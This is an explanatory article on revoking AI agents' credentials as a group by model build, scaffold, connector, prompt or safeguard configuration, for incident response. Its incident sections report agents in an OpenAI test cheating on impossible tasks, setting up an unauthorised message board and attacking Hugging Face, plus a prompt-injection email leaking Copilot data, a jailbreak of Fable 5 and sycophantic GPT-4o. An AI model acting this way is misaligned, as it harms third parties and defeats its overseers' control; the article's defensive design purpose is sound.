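# Revoking AI agents as a group by model version, scaffold or other shared attribute

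## What does it mean to revoke AI agents as a group?

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it act through tools, accounts and networks, for example by sending mail, placing orders or changing code. For most of these actions, the agent needs a credential, which is a token or certificate that it presents to a service to gain access. Population-level revocation means withdrawing the credentials of every agent that shares a recorded attribute, such as the model version. The usual alternative is to withdraw the credentials of one agent that has done something wrong. Group revocation is useful when a fault is in a component that many agents share. For example, if a model update makes agents pay invoices twice, and operators stop each agent only after someone reports it, the unreported agents keep paying twice.

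In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. According to The National Law Review's summary, these include pausing similar agents once some have gone wrong. By contrast, Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a commercial kill switch promoted as a way to stop a single agent while everything else keeps running.

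### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as the underlying machine-learning model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around the model that runs its loop, memory, prompts and tool calls. Most agents also have tool integrations, which connect them to outside services such as mail, payments or code hosting.

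In an invented example, a furniture retailer runs a purchasing agent that reorders stock. The agent uses model M 4.2 inside scaffold S 1.8 and writes to suppliers through mail connector T 3.1. It holds credentials for the mail service, the retailer's payment account and several suppliers' ordering systems. A million agents run on M 4.2, nearly all of them doing other work for other companies.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and state. Chan, Wei and their co-authors compare it to a process in an operating system. A computer gives each running program a process number, even when two copies of the same program are open, and can then slow or stop one of them. They add in a footnote that an instance need not have a machine to itself, because a provider may batch the model calls of many instances on the same hardware. Shutting down a server is therefore a poor way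 to stop one agent, since it may also stop other agents, and another server may handle the agent's next call.

Credentials allow finer control, and they involve more than one party. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the credential standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), explains the roles using a university degree as an example. The university is the issuer, which creates the credential; the graduate is the holder; and an employer's system is the verifier, which checks the credential before the employer makes a hiring decision. For the purchasing agent, the issuer might be the retailer's own identity system or the mail provider, and the verifiers are the mail server, the bank and a supplier's ordering page. An issuer can withdraw a credential, but the withdrawal takes effect only if the verifier checks for it.

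### One aircraft or every aircraft of its type

To stop the right agents, people need a way to identify them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from how aviation identifies aircraft. An ID belongs to one particular Boeing 747, though it may also carry information about some or all 747s. An aircraft's tail number leads to its own incident and maintenance history. An airline that finds bird-strike damage would use the tail number to ground that one aircraft, whereas a design flaw in a part concerns every aircraft that has the part.

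They assume that an AI system's identifier has two parts, written system_identifier:instance_identifier. The first part is the same for all instances of a system and the second is unique to each instance. If the underlying model changes, the system identifier should change too. A version that a customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the customer's own data, should get a new system identifier that links back to the original, since the extra training can change how the system behaves.

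Besides the identifier, an ID can contain or link to attributes, which can be more or less specific. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors illustrate this with records of past incidents for increasingly broad groups. They start with a single instance, then move to instances whose system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) contain harmful instructions, all the instances of one user, all incidents involving both hospitals and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, that version as a whole, and every version of GPT-4. They were describing what a service might want to look up before dealing with an agent, but any of these descriptions could also define which agents an order covers.

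The paper argues mainly for identifying individual instances. Instances of the same system can behave differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one or one malfunctions, and existing tools do not tell them apart across services. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that gathers recommendations across many websites starts to spam forums and overload services. Each service sees the agent's ID, blocks the agent and notifies the deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for its users. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down. Without IDs, a service could still cancel the agent's access token and block its network address, but the agent could move to services it had not yet used, where the token would not help anyone recognise it. The paper concedes that the disruption might be minor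 and that a deployer might ignore the notices.

Instance identifiers alone can hide a fault that many instances share. Suppose a thousand instances of the same system each misbehave once, each at a different service. No instance identifier appears twice, so a deployer that sorts complaints by instance sees a thousand unrelated incidents. Sorting by system identifier would show that all the complaints involve the same system. This is a reason to have both halves of the identifier even if the deployer never issues a group order.

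*Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives further reasons to use IDs in incident response. An agent can split a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces for sub-agents to do, and an ID could link the sub-agents' activities to the agent that created them. An ID could also expose an agent that harms several parties on different platforms. Existing tools do this badly. OAuth tokens, which users grant to let software access their accounts, and API keys each work for only one service, so they cannot connect an agent's activity at a bank with its activity at a mail provider, or a sub-agent with its parent. IP addresses change, and several users can share one.

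A parent agent and its sub-agents form a small group, defined by descent. Chan and colleagues also describe a very large group, made up of every agent that uses a service. The service could route agents through a separate "agent channel" and shut that channel during an incident, for example when a malicious text or image spreads from agent to agent as a worm, while human customers carry on as before. This doesn't require knowing any agent's model or scaffold, but it cuts off every agent using the service. Revocation by attribute is meant to stop fewer agents while still reaching all the ones with the fault.

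### Revocation, suspension and quarantine

People use "revoke" for several actions that have different consequences. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C standard for publishing the status of credentials, separates two of them. Revocation irreversibly cancels a credential's validity. Suspension temporarily prevents its acceptance, and the party that imposed the suspension can lift it. Help Net Security writes that JetStream's switch revokes access but also that its actions are reversible, so by these definitions the switch suspends agents.

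After a true revocation, unlike a suspension, each agent needs a new credential from the issuer before it can work again. This is a nuisance at worst for one agent but a large burden for a million. Both measures are commonly called "population-level revocation", but an order given on early suspicion would more sensibly be a suspension.

Neither step is a judgment of the agent. Longley and colleagues note that status information concerns the credential and may not apply to what the credential represents. For example, a university might revoke a digital degree certificate because someone compromised the mechanism that signed it, and the graduate would still have the degree. An agent that loses its credential in a group order may likewise have done nothing wrong. The standard also allows one party to issue a credential and another to control its status, for technical, legal or political reasons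 among others, so the party that can stop an agent can be different from the one that admitted it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's credentials: registered, active, suspended and retired. The retired state keeps revocation separate from deletion so that the audit record survives. The paper's reasons for revoking a credential include leaks, abnormal patterns of calls, the removal of a tool, and a change of prompt or model. Under this approach, the retailer's move from M 4.2 to a later model could itself be a reason to withdraw the purchasing agent's old credential, even if nothing had gone wrong.

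Quarantine is a separate measure that cuts an agent off from other systems and keeps its state for investigation. The US practices of October 2026 call for preserving model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), environments, logs and tool calls, including those that a control rejected. Withdrawing a credential does not by itself preserve any of this. If the mail service starts rejecting the purchasing agent's requests, the scaffold may retry, overwrite its working memory or crash. An engineer who then deletes the instance destroys the best evidence of what happened.

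### What an agent can still do without its credentials

The model still runs after a revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for agents in which each counterparty operates a check, the "legal interlock", that refuses any interaction under a credential that has expired or been reported to it as revoked. An agent that keeps running after the order can therefore complete interactions covered by the scheme until news of the revocation reaches the counterparty's interlock or the credential expires.

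The main advantage of revocation is that it doesn't require the agent's cooperation. An instruction to stop works only if the agent or its scaffold obeys it, whereas a service can refuse a revoked credential whatever the agent does. The same paper adds that revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those an agent has passed down to sub-agents, so nobody has to find the sub-agents separately. The paper contrasts revocation with controls on the running software, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which can freeze an agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and keep it from resuming.

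With all its credentials revoked, the purchasing agent could not send mail, pay or place orders at any service that checks them. It could still draft messages, change files on its own machine, read public web pages, and use supplier sites that ask for no credential or never check its status. If the revocation covered only the mail credential, the agent could still use the payment account. Where users run agents themselves, without a deployer, there may be no ID to revoke. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) leaves that case for future work and adds that people could lend an ID or pass on what they gained with it.

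Stopping the machine can leave an agent's credentials working. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating a single host may not contain an agent that reaches many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. Participants also worried that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In a serious incident, an operator would probably want to withdraw the credentials first and then freeze the software that uses them.

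### Five orders against one agent

Suppose the purchasing agent starts sending suppliers the same purchase order twice. A revocation order could name the instance, the operator, the connector, the scaffold or the model. The agent and the figures below are invented, and the figures assume that a revocation order withdraws all the credentials of every agent it covers.

| Order against | Agents stopped | Who else stops | Who keeps running |
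|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | 1 | Nobody | Every other agent with the same versions, at the retailer and elsewhere |
| The operator (the retailer) | 300 | The retailer's customer-service and bookkeeping agents, on any model | Agents with the same versions at other companies |
| Connector T 3.1 | 60,000 | Agents on any model or scaffold that use this connector | Agents on M 4.2 or S 1.8 that use another mail connector or none |
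| Scaffold S 1.8 | 250,000 | Agents in this scaffold that never send mail | Agents on M 4.2 in other scaffolds |
| Model M 4.2 | 1,000,000 | Agents on this model in every trade | Agents with S 1.8 or T 3.1 on other models |

The groups in the table overlap, but they are not nested. Suppose 50,000 of the 250,000 agents in scaffold S 1.8 run on models other than M 4.2. The order against M 4.2 would miss those 50,000, even though it covers four times as many agents as the order against the scaffold.

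Now suppose engineers trace the double orders to the way S 1.8 resends a message when T 3.1 is slow to confirm delivery. Only agents with both components have the fault. If there are 20,000 of them, and 4,000 run on other models, the order against M 4.2 would stop 984,000 agents that do not have the fault and leave 4,000 running that do. The order against the instance would stop one faulty agent and leave 19,999 running. An order's revocation rule is the condition that states which agents it covers. Here, the right rule covers agents that have both scaffold S 1.8 and connector T 3.1.

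An order against a connector can also be read in two ways, unlike the other orders. The mail service could block T 3.1 itself, so that 60,000 agents lose access to mail but otherwise keep working, and the purchasing agent can still pay invoices. Or issuers could withdraw every credential of every agent that uses T 3.1, as the table assumes. Blocking the connector takes little work, because the mail service only has to recognise T 3.1, which may come from a different developer. Withdrawing credentials works only if the issuers already have a record of which agents use T 3.1.

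## Which faults do many agents share at once?

A correlated fault is a defect that many agents have at once because they share the component that contains it. That component may be the model, the safeguards around the model, the scaffold, a connector, or instructions and memory that many instances read. A revocation rule works only if it names the component with the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates system factors, which stay the same wherever people use an agent, from contextual factors, which depend on the task, the tools and the information the agent meets. A flaw from training is therefore present in every agent that uses the model, but a malicious web page affects only the agents that read it.

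### Model updates and safeguards

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began rolling the update back on 28 April.

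The exact build identifies which agents were exposed to this fault, because the model's name covers several builds. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT's custom version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. During the rollback, the name covered two builds at once. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users already had the older version back, while paying users were due to get it later that day.

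OpenAI could roll back the model before it fully understood the cause, because it only needed to know which build was bad. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company had made several training changes that each looked beneficial, and that it suspected the combination had made the model sycophantic. Identifying which change was to blame matters more for training the next build.

Two agents can also run the same model with different safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and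 about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents had the cyber safeguards, system prompts or automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says that it switches safeguards off in such tests to measure what a model can do, and that its production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

An order against GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have stopped agents that members of the public were running with the safeguards on, and missed the model that did most of the damage. The useful attribute for revocation was the test configuration. In this case OpenAI had removed the safeguards on purpose. If someone instead discovered a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), it would expose the agents whose combination of model version and safeguards lets the prompt through.

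### Scaffolds, connectors and shared instructions

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained correctly that it had become worse at its job. Willison (2026) summarises Anthropic's account, which traced the complaints to three separate faults in the scaffold, not to the models. One fault came from a change on 26 March that cleared the agent's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The scaffold should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.

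According to gu-log (2026), the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork also had these faults, but agents that called the same Claude models directly through Anthropic's API did not. The attribute to look for was the scaffold code that the three products shared, with its version number, because a rule naming the model would have stopped healthy agents and a rule naming only Claude Code would have missed faulty ones. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* dates the fix for the idle-session bug to version 2.1.101 on 10 April.

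Connectors can expose agents whose own software works as designed. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking anything malicious. The email contained instructions, which Copilot picked up when it retrieved the message to answer the user's question. The exposed agents in this case are the Copilot agents that can read incoming mail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the case as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented harm to a customer. Attackers can also compromise the connector itself, as they did with the Salesloft Drift integration in 2025. The exposed group is then the agents that use the integration, whatever model each one runs on.

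A shared instruction can spread a fault without any change to code. In May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues note that a developer's system prompt applies by default in the developer's own interface but may be absent when customers call the model from their own software. The relevant attribute is therefore the prompt version, since an order against the Grok model could have stopped agents that never received the instruction.

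The instruction does not need to be malicious, either. Anthropic has reported its own incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recounts that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Every agent given that description started with the same false belief.

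Memory raises a similar problem when many agents read from one store, since an attacker or another agent can write something harmful into it. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) recommend logging every read and write to memory so that investigators can detect tampering. They warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually. Access records would show which agents could have read the harmful entry, but investigators need the memory log to find out which ones did.

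In the Hugging Face incident, the test was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of them set up a message board that worked much like a shared memory. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and agents that arrived later picked up plans, tools and assignments from it. Whether an agent had read the board is a better predictor of its next actions than its model version.

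### Exposed, triggered and harmful agents

An agent is exposed to a fault if it has the faulty component. It triggers the fault when it meets the condition that sets the fault off, and it does harm when the resulting behaviour damages someone. In the Claude Code case, every session on an affected version was exposed to the idle-session bug, but only those that sat idle for over an hour triggered it, and a user who noticed the forgetfulness in time might only have been annoyed. A credential is unlikely to record how long a session has been idle, so a revocation order against that bug would have had to cover every exposed session.

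The three groups differed greatly in size at OpenAI. Researchers there launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. They all shared the test set-up, so a cautious responder would count them all as exposed. Roughly 1,200 took part on the message board, which no one had authorised, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimated that around 30 to 40% of its tasks were like this, so a large part of the population had a likely trigger from the start.

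Some of the other 500 agents on the board may never have had an opportunity to join the attack, because agents arrived in batches and their runs ended at different times, many of them together early on 12 July. The counts are therefore not evidence that the 500 refused. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly, and at most 53 stayed out. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, but they found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

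This means a responder could not safely have left the 500 running. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% during 11 July, so a responder who stopped only the agents already seen attacking would have had to stop more every hour. Stopping the 1,200 would have been better, and in a test environment, where no customer depends on the agents, stopping all of them would have done little harm.

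OpenAI had taken action against this group of agents before the attack. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded and compromised a shared internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It tightened the service's controls and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board.

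OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the board were trained while an earlier board, also unintended, existed. This doesn't prove that training taught them to look for one. But the restarted tests used the same research model and benchmark and still lacked the safeguards, and withdrawing credentials had not changed any of this.

### Finding the component at fault

Responders usually begin with incident reports and a suspicion about which shared attribute is responsible. They test this by comparing the percentage of agents with the attribute that had an incident with the percentage among agents without it. The comparison can mislead when agents with that attribute also tend to share another.

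In an invented example, a mail service finds agents attaching the wrong customer's file to messages. It examines 20,000 agents, half of them on model M 4.2. Of the agents on M 4.2, 402 (4.0%) made the mistake, compared with 59 (0.6%) of those on other models. The rate on M 4.2 is almost seven times as high, so an order against the model looks justified. The service then splits the same agents by whether they use mail connector T 3.1.

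| | With connector T 3.1 | Without it | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M 4.2 | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) | 402 of 10,000 (4.0%) |
| Other models | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) | 59 of 10,000 (0.6%) |
| All models | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 11 of 11,000 (0.1%) | 461 of 20,000 (2.3%) |

Among agents with the same connector, the model makes no difference. M 4.2 appeared to be at fault because 80% of its agents use T 3.1, compared with 10% of the agents on other models. Statisticians call this confounding. An order against M 4.2 would have stopped 2,000 agents that do not have the faulty connector and missed 1,000 that do.

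If the failure rate had been high in only one cell of the table, such as M 4.2 with T 3.1, the fault would lie in the combination. Such faults are easy to miss when responders test one attribute at a time. If a tenth of the agents on a version have the bad combination and 5% of that tenth fail, the failure rate for the whole version is only about 0.5%.

In July 2026, a fault of this kind appeared in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's model calls to different providers. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), of LiteLLM, report that versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching, which saves money by reusing text that the model has already processed. The fault occurred only when Claude Code sessions used one of these versions and reached the model through one particular interface of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. Customers who reported the problem saw the share of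 requests served from the cache fall from roughly 90% to between 25 and 45%, and their daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still succeeded and the answers were correct, so comparing error rates would not have revealed the fault. A billing fault hardly justifies revocation, but responders looking for a more dangerous fault would also have to choose the right metric.

A count of complaints means little without the number of agents that run each model version, because a popular version can collect the most complaints even if it is the most reliable. Public incident records rarely include this number. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of agent-related events but declined to estimate failure rates from them.

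Incident data can mislead when records reach a registry by different routes. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, among the generative systems that acted as agents, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% for systems that need a person's approval. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this pattern does not identify an effect of autonomy. Across the whole registry, vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations almost never involve actual harm (5 of 285 records), while attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker usually do (179 of 202). The approval-gated group contains only two records of these more harmful kinds, while the fully autonomous group contains 33. A vendor's data can mislead in the same way if its enterprise customers file detailed incident reports and its free users leave without reporting anything.

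An experiment avoids much of this, because the investigators decide which agents get the attribute. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. Internal tests looked fine, but after users complained, the company ran ablation tests, in which engineers remove one component at a time and measure what changes. According to devtake, these showed a 3% drop in quality on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

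Small effects like this take many test runs to detect. An engineer needs about 3,000 runs of each version to tell a success rate of 77% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. The tests must also match what users run. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public, that the idle-session bug appeared only in stale sessions, and that the company's test suite was too narrow to pick up a 3% drop.

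Timing is hard to interpret when several faults occur close together. Anthropic's first change, a lower default for how much the agent reasons before it acts, lasted from 4 March to 7 April. The idle-session bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and the word limits came less than a week after that bug ended. According to gu-log, the three looked to users like one giant regression. In a published independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls, Stella Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Such an audit can establish that behaviour changed and roughly when, but dividing the change among three faults, two of which overlapped for almost two weeks, probably requires access to the scaffold's release history.

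This work takes longer than an emergency allows. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 in API credits, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made errors. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. An emergency order will therefore often be based on a table like the one above with incomplete counts, which is one more reason to make the order a suspension.

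### When different models fail alike

A rule that names one model version misses any agents on other models that have the same fault. Kim and colleagues studied how often models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

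These are answers to test questions and judgments of résumés, so they don't show that an email which hijacks one company's agent will hijack another's, but they do make it unsafe to assume that it won't. Two recent incidents are weak evidence that models share faults. Anthropic's word limits lowered quality on two Opus versions, and agents on two OpenAI models joined the attack on Hugging Face. In each incident the models came from one developer and shared the surrounding conditions, so we can't tell whether the cause was a weakness the models had in common or those conditions. How to determine whether vulnerabilities and incidents generalise is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues.

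Before deciding which agents to revoke, responders can run the triggering input on agents with other models to see whether they share the fault. If only M 4.2 fails, model version is the right attribute to use. If unrelated models also fail, revoking only that version would leave many exposed agents running, and customers might move their work from the suspended model to another with the same weakness. If nearly every model fails on the same malicious email, no recorded attribute will identify the exposed agents, except perhaps their access to mail, so blocking the email or the action it is meant to trigger would do more good than choosing a model to suspend.

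## What must an agent's credential record?

Once responders know which component is at fault, they need a list of the agents that have it, and many credentials in use today can't supply one. According to *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an agent platform usually registers with a service under a single client identifier and runs all its agents under it, so thousands of agents may appear to the service as one client. The document is one engineer's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

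Many organisations record even less. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If some of the agents on a shared key are faulty, the service has to cut off every agent on that key or none.

### The fields that a group order needs

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model; the configured agent, which is the model with a particular system prompt and set of tools; the workload, which is the process running on a particular machine; and the delegated identity, which is the authority that a person or organisation has passed to the agent. Faults occur at all four levels, so a credential needs fields for each. The table derives these fields from the orders that responders might have to give.

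| Field | Fault that it isolates | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider and exact build | A bad update, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Responders have to stop every build that has the same name |
| Safeguard configuration | A jailbreak that gets past one set of safeguards, or a test run with safeguards off | The order also stops agents whose safeguards block the prompt |
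| Scaffold and full version | A bug in the loop or the memory handling, such as Claude Code's idle-session bug | Responders blame the model and stop healthy agents in other scaffolds |
| System-prompt digest | An unauthorised or badly worded instruction | Agents that never received the instruction stop too |
| Tool integrations with versions | A hijacked connector, or one that confirms deliveries late | The service can block the connector, but issuers can't find the agents that used it |
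| Shared memory stores | A harmful entry that many agents read | Responders have to stop all the operator's agents |
| Operator | One company's misconfiguration or stolen account | The order reaches other companies, and nobody knows whom to call |
| Issuer | A stolen signing key or careless checks at one issuer | Verifiers have to distrust every issuer's credentials |
| Parent agent | A hijacked agent that has started sub-agents | Sub-agents with credentials of their own keep running |
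| Hosting environment | A bad machine image, or a faulty gateway between scaffold and model | Agents on sound machines stop as well |
| Issue time | Credentials granted while an attacker controlled the issuer | The issuer has to withdraw everything it ever granted |
| Stopping behaviour | None: it limits the damage that the order itself does | Verifiers cut agents off halfway through a payment or a repair |

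The version fields need to record the full version number. A credential that recorded only "version 2" would group Claude Code agents that have the idle-session bug with those that have the fix. The hosting field should include the route from the scaffold to the model, because the LiteLLM caching fault occurred on only one route.

A system-prompt digest is a short string that software computes from the full text of the prompt. Agents with identical prompts have identical digests, and nobody can recover the prompt from the digest. But changing one character of the prompt changes the whole digest, so a digest can only identify exact matches. If the scaffold inserts the date or a customer's name into the prompt, every instance may end up with its own digest, and a rule that names one digest would cover one agent. The issuer can avoid this by computing the digest from the template, before the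 scaffold fills in the details. Even then, if someone pastes the same harmful instruction into fifty different templates, responders would have to find fifty digests, and they would need the operators to search the prompt texts.

The parent field is more useful if it lists an agent's whole line of descent, not just its immediate parent. If each credential names only one parent, responders have to search one generation at a time while the agents continue to create new ones. In McGuinness's draft, each sub-agent presents its own evidence to get its own token, and that token keeps the entries of the agents above it. A hijacked agent can't hide its identity by working through sub-agents, because its entry appears in all their tokens. The draft adds no rules for chains that cross into another company's platform, where the record depends on what the two companies have agreed.

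The stopping-behaviour field records how an agent should be stopped, while the other fields help responders choose which agents to stop. Suppose an order to stop reaches the purchasing agent after it has told the bank to pay an invoice but before it has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it may pay the invoice again. The field could allow it a minute to finish the current payment. The issuer should set this value, up to a maximum, and responders should be able to override it. Otherwise a hijacked agent could claim that stopping it is always dangerous.

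### A credential for the purchasing agent

The credential below is invented, like the agent, and it leaves out the formatting that a real standard would require.

```
credential          C-20417
issuer              Retailer's identity service
issued              5 October 2026, 08:00 UTC
expires             5 October 2026, 20:00 UTC
status              entry 20417 on the issuer's status list
operator            Furniture retailer
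instance            purchasing:0417
parent agents       stock-planning:0032
main model          M 4.2, build of 14 September 2026
  provider          Developer of M
  derived from      none
fallback model      M 3.9, build of 2 May 2026
safeguards          G 7
scaffold            S 1.8
prompt template     digest 9c41...07e2
connectors          mail T 3.1; payments U 2.0; supplier orders V 5.4
memory stores       supplier-notes
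host                cloud region 3, machine image 118
stopping            finish current payment, 60 seconds at most
signature           (issuer's signature over all the fields above)
```

A revocation rule might cover every agent that uses both scaffold S 1.8 and mail connector T 3.1, because that combination sends purchase orders twice. If an agent uses both, the issuer suspends its credential, and the agent has up to a minute to finish any payment in progress.

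A different revocation order covers agents that use the 28 September build of M 4.2 with safeguards G 6. The purchasing agent has an earlier build and newer safeguards, so it keeps running. If its credential had recorded only "M 4.2", responders would have had no grounds for exempting it.

Suppose M 3.9 turns out to misread invoice totals, and the revocation order covers every agent that can call M 3.9 and make payments. The order covers the purchasing agent because M 3.9 is its fallback model. It would not have been covered by an order limited to agents whose main model is M 3.9.

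Blank fields are most likely to affect that last rule. Suppose that of a million agents, 12,000 have credentials that list both M 3.9 and a payment connector, and another 300,000 have credentials that leave the fallback field blank. A blank doesn't mean that the agent has no fallback, so the check needs three possible results: match, no match and undetermined. Because the rule requires both conditions, an agent known to fail either one doesn't match. If only 40,000 of the agents with blank fields can make payments, the other 260,000 don't match, whatever fallback they use. That leaves 12,000 matches and 40,000 undetermined agents.

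An order should state what happens to undetermined agents. If issuers leave them running, operators can avoid orders by leaving fields blank, but stopping all 40,000 may stop many harmless agents. For this fault, issuers could suspend only the undetermined agents' payment credentials and restore them as operators supply the missing field.

### Why "model version" is hard to record

A provider can offer a model under a general name that always points to its newest build. When the provider replaces the build, the operator's configuration stays the same, so the operator has no event to record. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) counts providers silently changing the model among the new kinds of failure that agents bring.

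An issuer therefore can't rely on the name in the operator's settings. The operator could stay on a dated build, which keeps the field accurate, but the agent then misses the provider's fixes until someone moves it to a newer build. Alternatively, the provider could report which build answered each call, and the operator could tell the issuer when it changes. This keeps the agent up to date, but a provider that rolls out a build gradually may serve the old and new builds to the same agent within an hour.

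Fine-tuned variants cause the opposite problem, since one model can have thousands of descendants with different names. A hash of the weights, like the one for the system prompt, identifies a model exactly. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would expose a secret swap, but the hash of a fine-tuned variant doesn't show which model it came from. The credential therefore needs a "derived from" entry, like the link back to the original that Chan, Kolt and their co-authors recommend. An order can then cover M 4.2 and everything derived from it. Further training may have removed the fault from some variants, so it would help to test a sample before including them all.

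An exact build still doesn't identify the safeguards around a model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. If a credential recorded only the weights, agents running Fable 5 and agents running Mythos 5 would be in the same group.

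A credential that records only the product name can distinguish Fable from Mythos, but it can't show when Fable's safeguards have changed. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 kept the same name after this change, so a credential would need a safeguard field to distinguish the two configurations.

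That field can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing, because the provider runs the classifier. Suppose an agent received a month-long credential on 11 June that listed the launch safeguards. Fable 5 returned from suspension on 1 July with the new classifier. The agent's requests would then pass through that classifier while its credential still listed the old safeguards. An order revoking credentials that list the old safeguards would stop this agent even though it no longer had the weakness.

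Some agents also use more than one model during a task. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. An agent whose credential names only Fable 5 may therefore do part of its work on Opus 4.8. If an agent makes 200 model calls in a task and the classifier blocks 1% of them at random, the chance that at least one goes to Opus 4.8 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice, blocks depend on the task. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a debugging agent might switch models repeatedly while a purchasing agent never does.

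McGuinness defines the model field as the main model configured for the agent. Changing the main model invalidates it, but calling a fallback or auxiliary model does not. This is reasonable for a token that lasts an hour, since issuing a new one at every call would be impractical. But a revocation order against Opus 4.8 based on this field would miss every Fable agent that falls back to that model.

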